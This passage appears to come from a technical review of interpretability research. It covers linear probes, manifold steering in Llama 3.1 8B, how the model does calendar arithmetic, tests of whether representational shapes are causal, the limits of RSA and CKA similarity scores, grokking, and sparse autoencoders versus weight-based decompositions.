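Information can also be easy to decode but have little influence on a model's answers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models written descriptions of engineering sketches. The text listed the coordinates of points, lines and circles but not the relations between them. For a given pair of these elements, the model had to choose one of eight labels, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint".

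The researchers scored the labels with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.125. Linear probes on the models' activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such biases toward particular labels raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

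Steering didn't close the gap. The researchers steered three of the models by adding the average difference in activations between parallel and unconstrained pairs. Even at the strongest setting, this changed at most 7% of the answers to "parallel", about as many as random directions did. In the patching experiments, restoring clean activations after corrupting the input often restored the probe's original prediction, but this doesn't show that the models' answers depend on those activations.

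Liang and colleagues also trained probes on untrained copies of the networks, and those probes scored between 0.48 and 0.55. A decision-tree method reached about 0.70 using only the coordinates. Much of what the probes found was therefore carried over from the input, and the models may not have computed the relation.

The experiment still offers some support for readout. After fine-tuning on only 400 labelled pairs, the three models' own answers scored between 0.64 and 0.70, far above the decision trees' scores with the same pairs. The trained models' activations evidently gave fine-tuning a useful starting point, although fine-tuning may also have changed them. A probe can indicate what a network could quickly learn to use, which may be very different from what it uses now.

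### Steering along a curve

The interventions in the line-break study replaced one point on the counting curve with another, so they did not show whether the path between the points matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared whole paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages.

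They recorded the activation vector at the answer position in layer 28 of 32 and averaged the vectors of all questions with the same correct answer. For example, "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday" both went into the average for Friday. After reducing the data to 64 principal components, they drew a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order.

They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. An output is a set of probabilities, which might be 90% for Friday and 5% each for Thursday and Saturday. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, as

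√(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If every day has the same 90-and-5 pattern, Friday is 0.76 from Saturday, 0.97 from Sunday and 1 from Monday. The straight-line distance soon stops growing, while adding up the steps between neighbours gives 0.76, 1.52 and 2.28.

Across the four tasks, distances along the activation curve correlated more strongly with distances along the output curve (0.89 to 0.999) than straight-line distances between activations did (0.36 to 0.89).

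These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers used the known order of the days and letters for both curves. If the gaps between neighbours are fairly even on each curve, the distance along either one depends mostly on the number of steps, so the two distances will agree whatever the shapes of the curves. A scrambled alphabet would probably give a high correlation too, as long as both curves used the same scrambled order. Comparing straight-line distances in one space with those in the other would be fairer.

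The steering experiment is more informative. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with 50 successive points along a path from one day's average to the other's, using both curved and straight paths. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. On average, outputs along the straight line were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those along the curve.

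They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an algorithm to search for activations that would produce each output on it. The activations it found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the curve first and the straight line second. In the last column, the first figure measures how well the path from the reverse search fits the activation curve.

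| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve | Distance from normal outputs while steering | Fit to the activation curve (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Part of the jump along the straight line may come from the way a model turns activations into probabilities. If the log odds depend linearly on the activations, as they do at the last layer, their values halfway along a straight line are the averages of those at the ends. For example, a line might run from Monday to Thursday, with only those days and the two between them counted as possible answers. At the Monday end, the log-probabilities of the four days, relative to Monday's, might be 0, −4, −6 and −7. At the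 Thursday end, they might be the same numbers in reverse order, relative to Thursday's. The averages are −3.5 for Monday and Thursday and −5 for Tuesday and Wednesday, so at the midpoint the model gives Monday and Thursday 41% each and Tuesday and Wednesday 9% each.

If the log-probabilities fall as they do in a normal distribution, with values of 0, −1, −4 and −9, the same straight line gives Tuesday and Wednesday 44% each. So whether straight steering skips the neighbours depends on how the probabilities fall for more distant answers. The layers after layer 28 complicate the real case, but the jump alone doesn't prove that the model has left the region where it works properly.

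### Grids and a mountain car

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a structure that the model couldn't have learned from its training text. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The average activations for the 25 squares formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet moved the predicted position horizontally and barely changed its height, and steering along the other axis did the opposite. Steering in a straight line again made the predicted position jump between squares.

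The same study includes the network from Goodfire's essay that predicts images of a car in a valley. The researchers steered its predictions from a car near the bottom of the valley to one high on the hillside. Steering along the curve produced images of the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line made the car blurred or ambiguously placed before it jumped to the end position. The curve folds back on itself, so some positions that are far apart in the valley have nearby activation vectors.

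For the car, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activation vectors, so both curves came from the same activations. The images are better evidence because the network produced them itself.

### The points on the curve and the path between them

Steering along a fitted curve might succeed only because it stays near activations the model already produces. Wurgaft and colleagues would accept much of this explanation, since in their theory the curve is the shortest route if distance counts for more in sparsely visited parts of activation space. But the explanation makes their main result less surprising. The path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activation for questions whose answer is Tuesday, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" there.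 A path through the same averages in a scrambled order would probably give answers in that order.

A useful control would be to join neighbouring averages with short straight lines, which pass through the same points in the same order without following a smooth curve. If this worked equally well, the positions of the points would matter but how the path bends between them wouldn't.

The failure of the long straight path still shows that the region between distant days doesn't contain a gradual transition from one to the other. The reverse test also remains partly valid, because the researchers specified only the outputs and the search ended near the curve. However, they searched only the first 32 of the principal components they had used to fit the curve, so the search couldn't have found a solution outside them.

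A more practical objection is that straight steering often works. Adding one fixed vector has made models write about the Golden Gate Bridge or refuse harmless requests. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a study by Bigelow and others, who found that if a concept lies along a direction, steering along it raises the concept's log-probability predictably and linearly. Even on the weekday ring, the straight and curved paths end at the same point, so either works if the only goal is to turn Monday into Thursday.

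The curve still matters to someone who wants to stop partway or change one property without disturbing another. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, straight steering reached the right mean but widened the distribution. Reaching the target is also poor evidence that a method has the right geometry. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that, as the number of classes grew, a learned geometry began to diverge from the model's behaviour along the path, though the path still ended on target.

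### Which circle does the adding

A model that represents the months as a circle could work out "six months after August" by turning halfway around it. Small networks trained only on arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, calculate on circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same with months, weekdays and hours, and found that it doesn't.

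They first located the calculation. For each layer, an algorithm searched for a small subspace that held the starting month and nothing else. To test a candidate, they copied that part of the activations from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the subspace holds the month, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October. At the last token of the question, this worked almost every time just before layer 18's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Just after that step, it usually failed, and they could swap the answer instead of the starting month. The model evidently combines the month and the number in that step.

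But the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the calculation. At layer 18, the model appears to hold an ordinary sum instead. August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

To check this, they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying activations from the months question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Questions with the answer "September" produced 9 or 21, depending on the sum. A calculation on a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished 9 from 21. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

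The sum itself lies on circles, but their periods fit base 10. A number's position goes around once every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, depending on the circle. Together, the circles identify the number, because numbers that share a position on one circle can differ on another. For example, 14 and 24 are both at position 4 on the circle of period 10 and both on the even side of the circle of period 2, but they are opposite each other on the circle of period 20.

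Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward step, perform most of this computation. They fall into groups, each of which adds the two numbers on a circle of one period. Switching off all 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that step reduced it only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even moved some probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

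They also steered the answers to the cyclic questions by moving activations around circles they had found with ordinary addition problems. This worked for questions about months, weekdays and hours, which is strong evidence that the model uses the number circles. But they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so some other part of the activations probably also carries the sum.

These results change what we can conclude from earlier work on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues showed that moving the input day around the circle changes the answer, so the model uses information the circle holds. But the model doesn't do its arithmetic there. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves at layer 28 of the same model, ten layers after the addition, so their steering changes an answer the model has already calculated. The model therefore doesn't calculate on the shape that best matches the concept.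 Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and don't explain how its later layers turn 14 into February.

### Four questions about 23 × 17

The circle of months shows that a shape can be real without having the role its name suggests. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) separated four claims that researchers often make together: that a concept is decodable, that its activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that concept, and that the output depends on the shape. They tested all four in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) while the models added and multiplied numbers of up to two digits.

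Their running example is 23 × 17 = 391. The written method starts by multiplying the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, then writing down the 1 and carrying the 2. A model might represent the 21, the carried 2 and the final digit 1. They studied 108 concepts, including quantities like these and simpler properties of the numbers. They read the activations at the equals sign in five layers of each model, both unprocessed and after two kinds of preprocessing. Each combination of model, layer, concept and preprocessing is a "cell", so one concept can appear in many cells.

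To test decodability, the researchers grouped the correctly answered problems by the final digit of the answer, so 23 × 17 = 391 went into the group for 1. The digit counted as decodable if the groups' average activations differed along at least one direction more than they did after shuffling the labels. This test is easy to pass. Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%) passed, but the subspaces of most pairs of concepts also overlapped more than chance would predict, so a probe for one concept could easily be decoding another.

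To identify the shape, they compared several candidates by how probable each one made the data, with an automatic penalty for unused flexibility. A circle would put the ten final digits around one turn, with 9 next to 0. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and the torus combines two circles with different periods. To qualify, a shape had to make the data about 150 times as probable as a smooth curve with no repeating pattern did. Of the 1,457 cells in which they fitted shapes, the ribbon did best in 1,208 and the torus in 230. For the final digit, the ribbon did best in GPT-J and Llama and the torus in Pythia. They compared only the shapes on their list, which may omit a better one.

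The ownership test removes the directions of related concepts and fits the shapes again. For the final digit of 23 × 17, the related concepts include the product of the ones digits, 3 × 7 = 21. The only products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for the final digit 1 is a weighted average of the activations for those three products. Removing the directions for the product therefore also removes the differences between the final digits, and the final digit's shape counts as "inherited". This happened in all 30 cells tested.

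Overall, 1,077 of 1,330 shapes (81%) were inherited and 253 were owned. The arithmetic makes some of these results inevitable, since none of the 217 cells for carries and answer digits owned their shapes. The rule is also strict, because a shape is owned only if its advantage over the plain curve grows when the related concepts are removed. On the logarithmic scale that Kumar and colleagues use, a shape whose advantage fell from 1,000 to 950 would count as inherited, although it kept nearly all of that advantage. The 81% figure is a good reason to doubt the label on a shape, but it doesn't mean that related concepts fully explain 81% of the shapes.

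To test causal use, the researchers replaced the activations' component along the shape's directions with its average over all problems. In the example, this erases what distinguishes an answer ending in 1 from the others. They also patched in the same component from another problem, such as 23 × 14 = 322, to see whether the output moved towards that problem's answer. Erasing the final digit's shape lowered the correct answer's score more than erasing random directions did. The average effect passed their threshold in GPT-J and Pythia but not in Llama.

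Across all 1,330 cells, erasing everything the probe used lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and erasing only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7. Erasing the shape therefore had 61% of the causal effect of erasing everything the probe used, though the shape had at most five dimensions and the probe typically used nine. For addition in Llama, the figure was only 32%. Some of what the probe finds affects the output but isn't part of the fitted shape.

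Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cells. This makes sense because ownership describes whether the researchers named the shape correctly. If the model uses the shape of the product 21 to produce the final 1, the output depends on that shape whichever concept the researchers were looking for.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. Of the 253 owned shapes, 103 affected the output, and 46 of those also met the strictest standard for identifying the shape. Several of the 46 are the same concept under different preprocessing, and the ownership test excluded many shapes that the models do use, so this result does not show that language models use 3% of their shapes.

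The causal test also can't show whether a model uses a curve or only the flat subspace that contains it. Erasing the five dimensions a ribbon occupies would have the same effect if the activations were spread throughout those dimensions. To show that a model uses the curve, researchers would have to move activations along it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, or explain a computation that needs it, as the line-break study did.

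### How much depends on one company

Goodfire employees have done much of the work on manifolds in language models, including the steering experiments and the study of addition. Wurgaft and Feucht are co-authors on each other's papers. People who share methods and a research programme may also overlook the same problems, and Goodfire, as an interpretability company, has an interest in showing that its approach gives better control over models.

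But some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday circle first, researchers at Anthropic studied line breaks, and Kumar and colleagues work at universities in the United States and India. The independent reproduction of Sarfati and colleagues' work confirmed the advantage of steering along the curve. Feucht and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest geometric explanation of how a model adds months, which one wouldn't expect from a team that only wanted to promote the idea.

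The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Weekdays, months, letters and ages have a familiar order, and the model's answer names a point on the curve directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge not testing concepts such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which have no agreed order and would affect a whole reply instead of one word.

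## Whether matching geometry shows matching computation

Researchers can use interventions to find out what a single model uses, but they can't patch activations into a human brain one neuron at a time, so to find out whether a model works like a brain region, they usually give both the same stimuli and compare the geometry of their responses. A high score is not necessarily evidence that the two systems compute the same thing.

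### Comparing two tables

A unit in a model has no obvious counterpart among the neurons of a brain, so researchers can't compare the two sets of activation vectors directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares the relations between stimuli instead. For each system, the researcher fills in a table with the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two tables:

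RSA = ρ(d_X, d_Y),

where d_X and d_Y list the distances in each table, counting every pair once, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* describes a typical case. Fifty natural images gave a 50 × 50 table, with 1,225 distinct pairs, for each layer of the model and each brain region. The distance between two images was 1 minus the correlation between their activity patterns.

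RSA can compare representations across species and recording methods. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential study that compared fMRI from people with single-neuron recordings from monkeys, both from the inferior temporal cortex.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices instead of distances. The researcher subtracts the average activation vector in each system, computes the two Gram matrices K_X and K_Y, and calculates

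CKA = Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of stimuli and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. As *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) puts it, this is essentially the angle between two Gram matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activity or rescaling all of it leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction doesn't.

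The four coloured shapes from earlier show how these scores behave. The square has one neuron for shape and one for colour. The tetrahedron with c = 0.5 adds a third, weaker neuron for XOR, so a linear readout can also extract XOR. Giving the square three extra copies of its shape neuron instead adds no information and doesn't let a linear readout extract anything new.

| Population compared with the original square | RSA | CKA | Can a linear readout extract XOR? |
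| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron with c = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Square with three extra shape neurons | 0.87 | 0.86 | No |

The population with the new ability gets a nearly perfect score, while the one with redundant neurons scores lower. Adding the XOR neuron doesn't change the RSA score because the order of the distances stays the same. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) generalizes the problem with copies by proving that two networks can meet its exact standard of alignment and still have a CKA below 1, because duplicating or rescaling units changes how much each contributes to the score.

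*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the standard way of estimating CKA can also inflate the score when there are many neurons and few stimuli. Even random activation vectors are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so two unrelated populations can have almost the same Gram matrix. An unbiased estimate corrects for this.

### What the score implies about readouts

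The Gram matrix determines what a penalised linear readout learns, so a measure that compares Gram matrices should also compare readouts. Harvey and colleagues work out how one such measure, CKA, does this. They assign each stimulus a random target value and fit the best linear readout of that target to each population. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each stimulus and add up the products. This sum is large if the readouts give similar answers. Averaged over many random targets, it equals the numerator of CKA, which the formula divides by each population's agreement with itself.

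This works because, when the only penalty is on large weights, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, where X is the table of activation vectors and z is the target. The readout's outputs are therefore proportional to K_X z, and those of a readout from the other population are proportional to K_Y z. Averaging the product of the two outputs over random targets leaves only the overlap between K_X and K_Y. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, penalises the size of the readout's outputs instead of its weights, so it is insensitive to stretching.

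In the four-stimulus example, the possible targets are combinations of shape, colour and XOR. Readouts of the square have strengths 4, 4 and 0 for these three properties, and readouts of the tetrahedron have strengths 4, 4 and 1. CKA is the cosine between these two lists, which is 0.98 because the two strong properties have the same strengths in both populations. A high CKA therefore means that readouts from the two populations are similar on average, with strongly represented properties counting most, but they can still differ completely on a weak property such as XOR.

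The average also treats all targets as equally relevant, although an animal or a model has to solve particular tasks. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing readouts for fixed targets when a researcher has a hypothesis about which ones matter. They also calculate the best and worst agreement over all targets.

### Rearranging the neurons

A table of responses has a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron. Representational geometry compares the rows. One can also compare the columns, treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the stimuli, so neurons that respond alike lie close together. In the retina, the neurons form separate clusters that match the known cell types, while in the primary visual cortex of mice they form a smooth continuum.

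In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the arrangement of the columns. They trained small image-recognition networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Each network had a layer of 800 units just before the output. Half of the networks were trained with an extra loss that pulled together the responses of units preferring the same digit and pushed apart those of units preferring different digits. Twenty networks of each kind learned to classify about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

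The first three rows of the table give similarity to ordinary networks. The third row uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points can match those within another.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
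| Overlap between the units that drive different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of channels with similar weights to prefer the same digit | 0.277 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in RSA and CKA weren't statistically significant, but the other four differences were. In the clustered networks, each digit depended more on its own group of units, and the weights fell more clearly into groups.

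Real neurons gave a similar result. Bertram and colleagues drew two samples of about 100 neurons each from 1,139 recorded retinal neurons. One sample was spread across the whole range of response types, and the other was packed into ten tight groups. The packed sample had a slightly higher RSA score against the full population (0.95) than the spread-out sample (0.89), even though it was less representative.

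These scores are insensitive partly by definition. As with the rotated mouse recordings, every neuron's tuning can change while the Gram matrix stays the same, and no measure based on that matrix can detect the change. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had established this, but their experiment also shows that ordinary training with one extra loss can produce networks that differ in this way.

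It is less clear that the two kinds of network compute different things. Both identify digits almost equally well, and the attribution figures depend on how the same work is divided among units. The blur test is the best evidence that they behave differently, but it is weak because the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the heavy blur levels. The extra loss also sharpened the units' tuning and changed their connections, so the arrangement of the units may not have caused the difference. When the researchers made the loss five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so the scores are at least somewhat sensitive to it.

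### When a network computes two things equally well

It is a more serious problem if similarity scores miss something a network clearly computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each property had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on lists they hadn't seen.

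The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each property explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up article by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), gives the figures as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components shows two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and no sign of the hard one. With only those two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy property but no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better on the hard property.

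Although the hard property accounted for only a small share of the variance, its representation still affected the network's output. Moving the activations along the average difference between "odd" and "even" changed the network's answer about the hard property for every test input, without affecting its answer about the easy one. Changing the hard answer also took a smaller shift than changing the easy one.

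RSA gave badly misleading results in this setting. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't look particularly similar even to one another. With several properties of each kind, networks trained on the hard ones looked more like networks trained on easy ones than like others trained on the same task. Using cosine distance instead of straight-line distance gave qualitatively similar results.

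Regression has the same weakness when researchers use it to predict one system's activity from another's. Suppose the network trained on both properties were the brain. A model that represented only the easy property would explain over half of the variation in the brain's activity, and one that represented only the hard property would explain about 5%. The first model would rank far higher on a leaderboard, although each computes one of the two properties.

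Researchers often judge such scores against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score a model could get, based on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. This estimate will be too low if two people compute the same hard property in incompatible formats, because neither person's brain activity will predict that part of the other's. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the property.

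Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the imbalance. Networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to represent a hard property. A network might store intermediate results about the four entries, which a regression on the final odd-or-even answer doesn't count. When the researchers trained the hard property first and counted every pattern of the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared. More than 5% of the network's activity was therefore related to the hard problem, but the researchers had to know which four entries to look at to find this out.

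The imbalance sometimes favours the harder property. Some image-recognition networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. One combination of training methods also gave the hard property a slight advantage in the simple networks. Researchers therefore can't correct for the imbalance by assuming that the weakest signals are always the most complex.

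A probe would have found the hard property here, because the network's output layer is itself a linear readout and decoded that property with perfect accuracy. This is an advantage of readout over methods that rank signals by variance, but only if the researcher thinks to test whether four particular entries have an odd sum.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The computer's activity contains every intermediate result, but in a format designed to be unreadable without the key. Two machines could perform the same calculation, one encrypted and one not, and have no recognisable geometry in common. Computing this way is generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason brains and trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

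A milder mismatch occurs in ordinary networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks and found that their CKA scores grouped them by architecture. Harvey and colleagues cite this as evidence that networks can solve a task with similar dynamics but different geometry. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that two systems compute differently.

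### Which part changes during learning

A network's representation and its readout can also improve at different speeds. Grokking provides the clearest examples. The network soon gets all its training examples right but stays near chance on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises abruptly. One explanation is that the network first adjusts its readout while its features stay almost fixed, and only later learns better features.

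Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by treating a network's last layer as the readout and everything before it as the representation. The tasks were addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and finding the sign of the product of a hidden set of three entries in a list of 40.

They tracked the representation using the critical dimension, a measure related to manifold capacity. They projected the activation vectors onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear readout could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate.

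The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training, so the representation was improving even while test accuracy barely changed. If the features had stayed fixed until grokking began, the critical dimension would have stayed level until then and dropped afterward. Depending on the task and the type of network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total improvement on training examples, and 5% to 50% of the improvement on new examples, came before accuracy on new examples started to rise.

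Chou and colleagues argue that the readout adjusted faster than the representation and fit the training examples before the representation was good enough for new ones. As evidence, they measured how well the learning signal for the last layer matched the correct labels. Before grokking, the match was much better for training examples than for new ones, and this gap closed as grokking finished. The gap was much smaller in networks that learned without grokking.

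This second measure doesn't separate the two parts as cleanly as their names suggest. For a linear last layer, the learning signal depends on the inner products of the activation vectors, so the measure is close to a CKA score between the representation and the labels. A gap between training and new examples therefore also reflects the representation's geometry. The split is also limited because each earlier layer reads out the one before it, and these earlier readouts all count as representation here.

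Comparing the network with a freshly trained probe isolates the readout more directly. Chou and colleagues did this for a reported case of grokking on MNIST, which used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and unusually large initial weights. Before the late rise in test accuracy, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The network also overfitted its training examples much more than the probe did. Standard training eliminated both problems and the grokking.

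Test accuracy can rise by the same amount whether the representation has improved steadily or has first gone through a period of damage. Two snapshots of a network can both score 100% on the training data and have quite different representations, so matching behaviour on a fixed set of examples does not determine the geometry.

### Comparing content instead of circuits

Defenders of RSA and CKA can reply to these criticisms that the measures were never meant to show that two systems have the same circuits, as Bertram and colleagues themselves note. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the table of distances as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. On this view, two regions that both separate faces sharply from houses have something important in common, whichever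 neurons produce that separation.

This answers the MNIST experiment well, because rearranging units need not change which digits the population separates. It is less effective against the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose networks computed a distinction that the geometry barely emphasised. A defender has to accept that how strongly the geometry emphasises a distinction can differ from how much the network uses it, and that RSA measures the emphasis.

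Whether two representations match also depends on what "content" means. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, whatever their geometry. By this definition, the square and the tetrahedron are perfectly similar, since both identify all four stimuli. But the retina would also count as similar to any later stage that lost no information, even if that stage made an object's identity much easier to read out. RSA and CKA are more useful for comparing stages of processing because they are sensitive to format.

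A high score, on enough stimuli and with an unbiased estimate, is evidence that two systems emphasise many of the same distinctions among those stimuli. For CKA, it also means that penalised linear readouts of the two systems would give similar outputs on average. A high score is enough to rule out a model that ignores a distinction the brain region emphasises. It doesn't show that the model computes everything the region computes, or that the two produce their outputs in the same way.

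To make a stronger claim, a researcher could compare readouts for specific targets, as Harvey and colleagues suggest. RSA gives the square and the tetrahedron a perfect score, but their readouts have zero agreement when the target is XOR.

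## Whether "encoding" describes language models

For Brette, activity is a code only if it corresponds to something, represents that thing to the system and helps cause behaviour. The last two conditions are hard to check in a brain, because researchers rarely know what the next neuron does with its input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, researchers can look up every weight that each layer applies to its input from the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores every token with a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix, which researchers can also inspect.

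### The readers inside a transformer

The unembedding matrix is the closest thing in a language model to a telegraph operator's code book. It has one row per token, and its entries are learned in training rather than chosen by an experimenter. Multiplying the activations by this matrix raises the score of "king" when they point in a certain direction, and anyone can check this by doing the same multiplication. The matrix doesn't understand what a king is, so it isn't the informed interpreter in Mirski and Bickhard's regress, but the multiplication doesn't require one.

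A transformer also resembles Brette's bureaucracy more than a brain does. Its layers run in a fixed order. Reading the residual stream doesn't change it, and each layer adds results for later layers to use. While the model computes one token, no information flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. Feedback occurs only when the chosen token becomes part of the next input. Brette's objection that coding theories ignore feedback therefore applies much less to transformers.

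His complaint about labels still applies to the middle layers, where the model has no built-in table with entries such as "truthful" or "Thursday" and the experimenter supplies those names. Everything a probe can decode would count as legible to the model if the test were whether later weights pick it up. In a typical small model, a residual stream with 768 dimensions feeds 3,072 neurons, each with its own weight vector. That many vectors will normally span the whole space, so almost any change in the activations alters the input to some neuron.

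A better test is whether changing the property changes what the model does next in a way that fits the label. The input day on the weekday circle passed this test, but the relations in engineering sketches failed. The objection that only the experimenter can read the code can therefore be answered for some decodable properties, but not all.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

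If the model uses only part of what its activations contain, a method that analyzes only the activations may pick out the wrong part. Goodfire makes this criticism of SAEs and related tools, which are trained on a layer's inputs and outputs without using the weights between them. One of its researchers says they reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and much less about the computations. Critics distinguish features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of the vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

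Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes 3x + 2y. In all its data, y happens to equal x². If its activation vectors are just copies of the two numbers, they lie on a parabola. A researcher looking for shapes would find a one-dimensional curve, and an SAE could learn directions that each represent a short segment of it. But the parabola comes from the data, and the network doesn't use it in its computation. For x = 2 and y = 7, a pair well off the curve, the network still returns 20. GPT-2's circle of months may be a real example of such unused structure, since GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, although it might use the circle for something else.

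The computation can also have structure that isn't apparent from the activations. For example, a weighted sum of ten neurons might approximate the square of a number. Only the direction in activation space given by the output weights affects the answer, and the nine perpendicular directions are by-products. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the important direction, so an SAE or PCA would be unlikely to find it.

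SAEs are trained to use few directions at a time, which can also mislead. Suppose that later layers read colour and shape separately in the earlier example of the red circle, blue circle, red triangle and blue triangle. An SAE with four directions could learn "red", "blue", "circle" and "triangle", two of which would be active for each stimulus. It could also learn one direction for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours the combinations, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

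Defenders of SAEs reply that an intervention can often distinguish the two kinds of feature. Moving a point off the parabola, for example, would not change the network's behavior. However, interventions can only test features that someone has already found. Defenders also reply that, in the ten-neuron case, a researcher could find the important direction immediately by calculating how the output changes with each neuron's activity. But that calculation uses information about the rest of the network, which is what the critics were asking for.

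A more relaxed answer is that interpretability is a kind of translation. Adding the effects of "red circle" and "red triangle" gives the effect of red things in general, so the dictionary of combinations is less convenient but not wrong. The critics reply that one could defend a list of individual neurons in the same way, even though people can't understand such a list, however complete and accurate it is. In their view, the whole task of interpretability is to choose the right units.

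The critics concede that their argument isn't conclusive. Their examples show how activations can mislead, but not how often this happens in large models. They conclude only that a good decomposition probably needs some information about how the model uses its activations.

### Starting from the weights

Parameter decomposition gets this information from the weights. It splits a weight matrix W into simple components, each made of two vectors:

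W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

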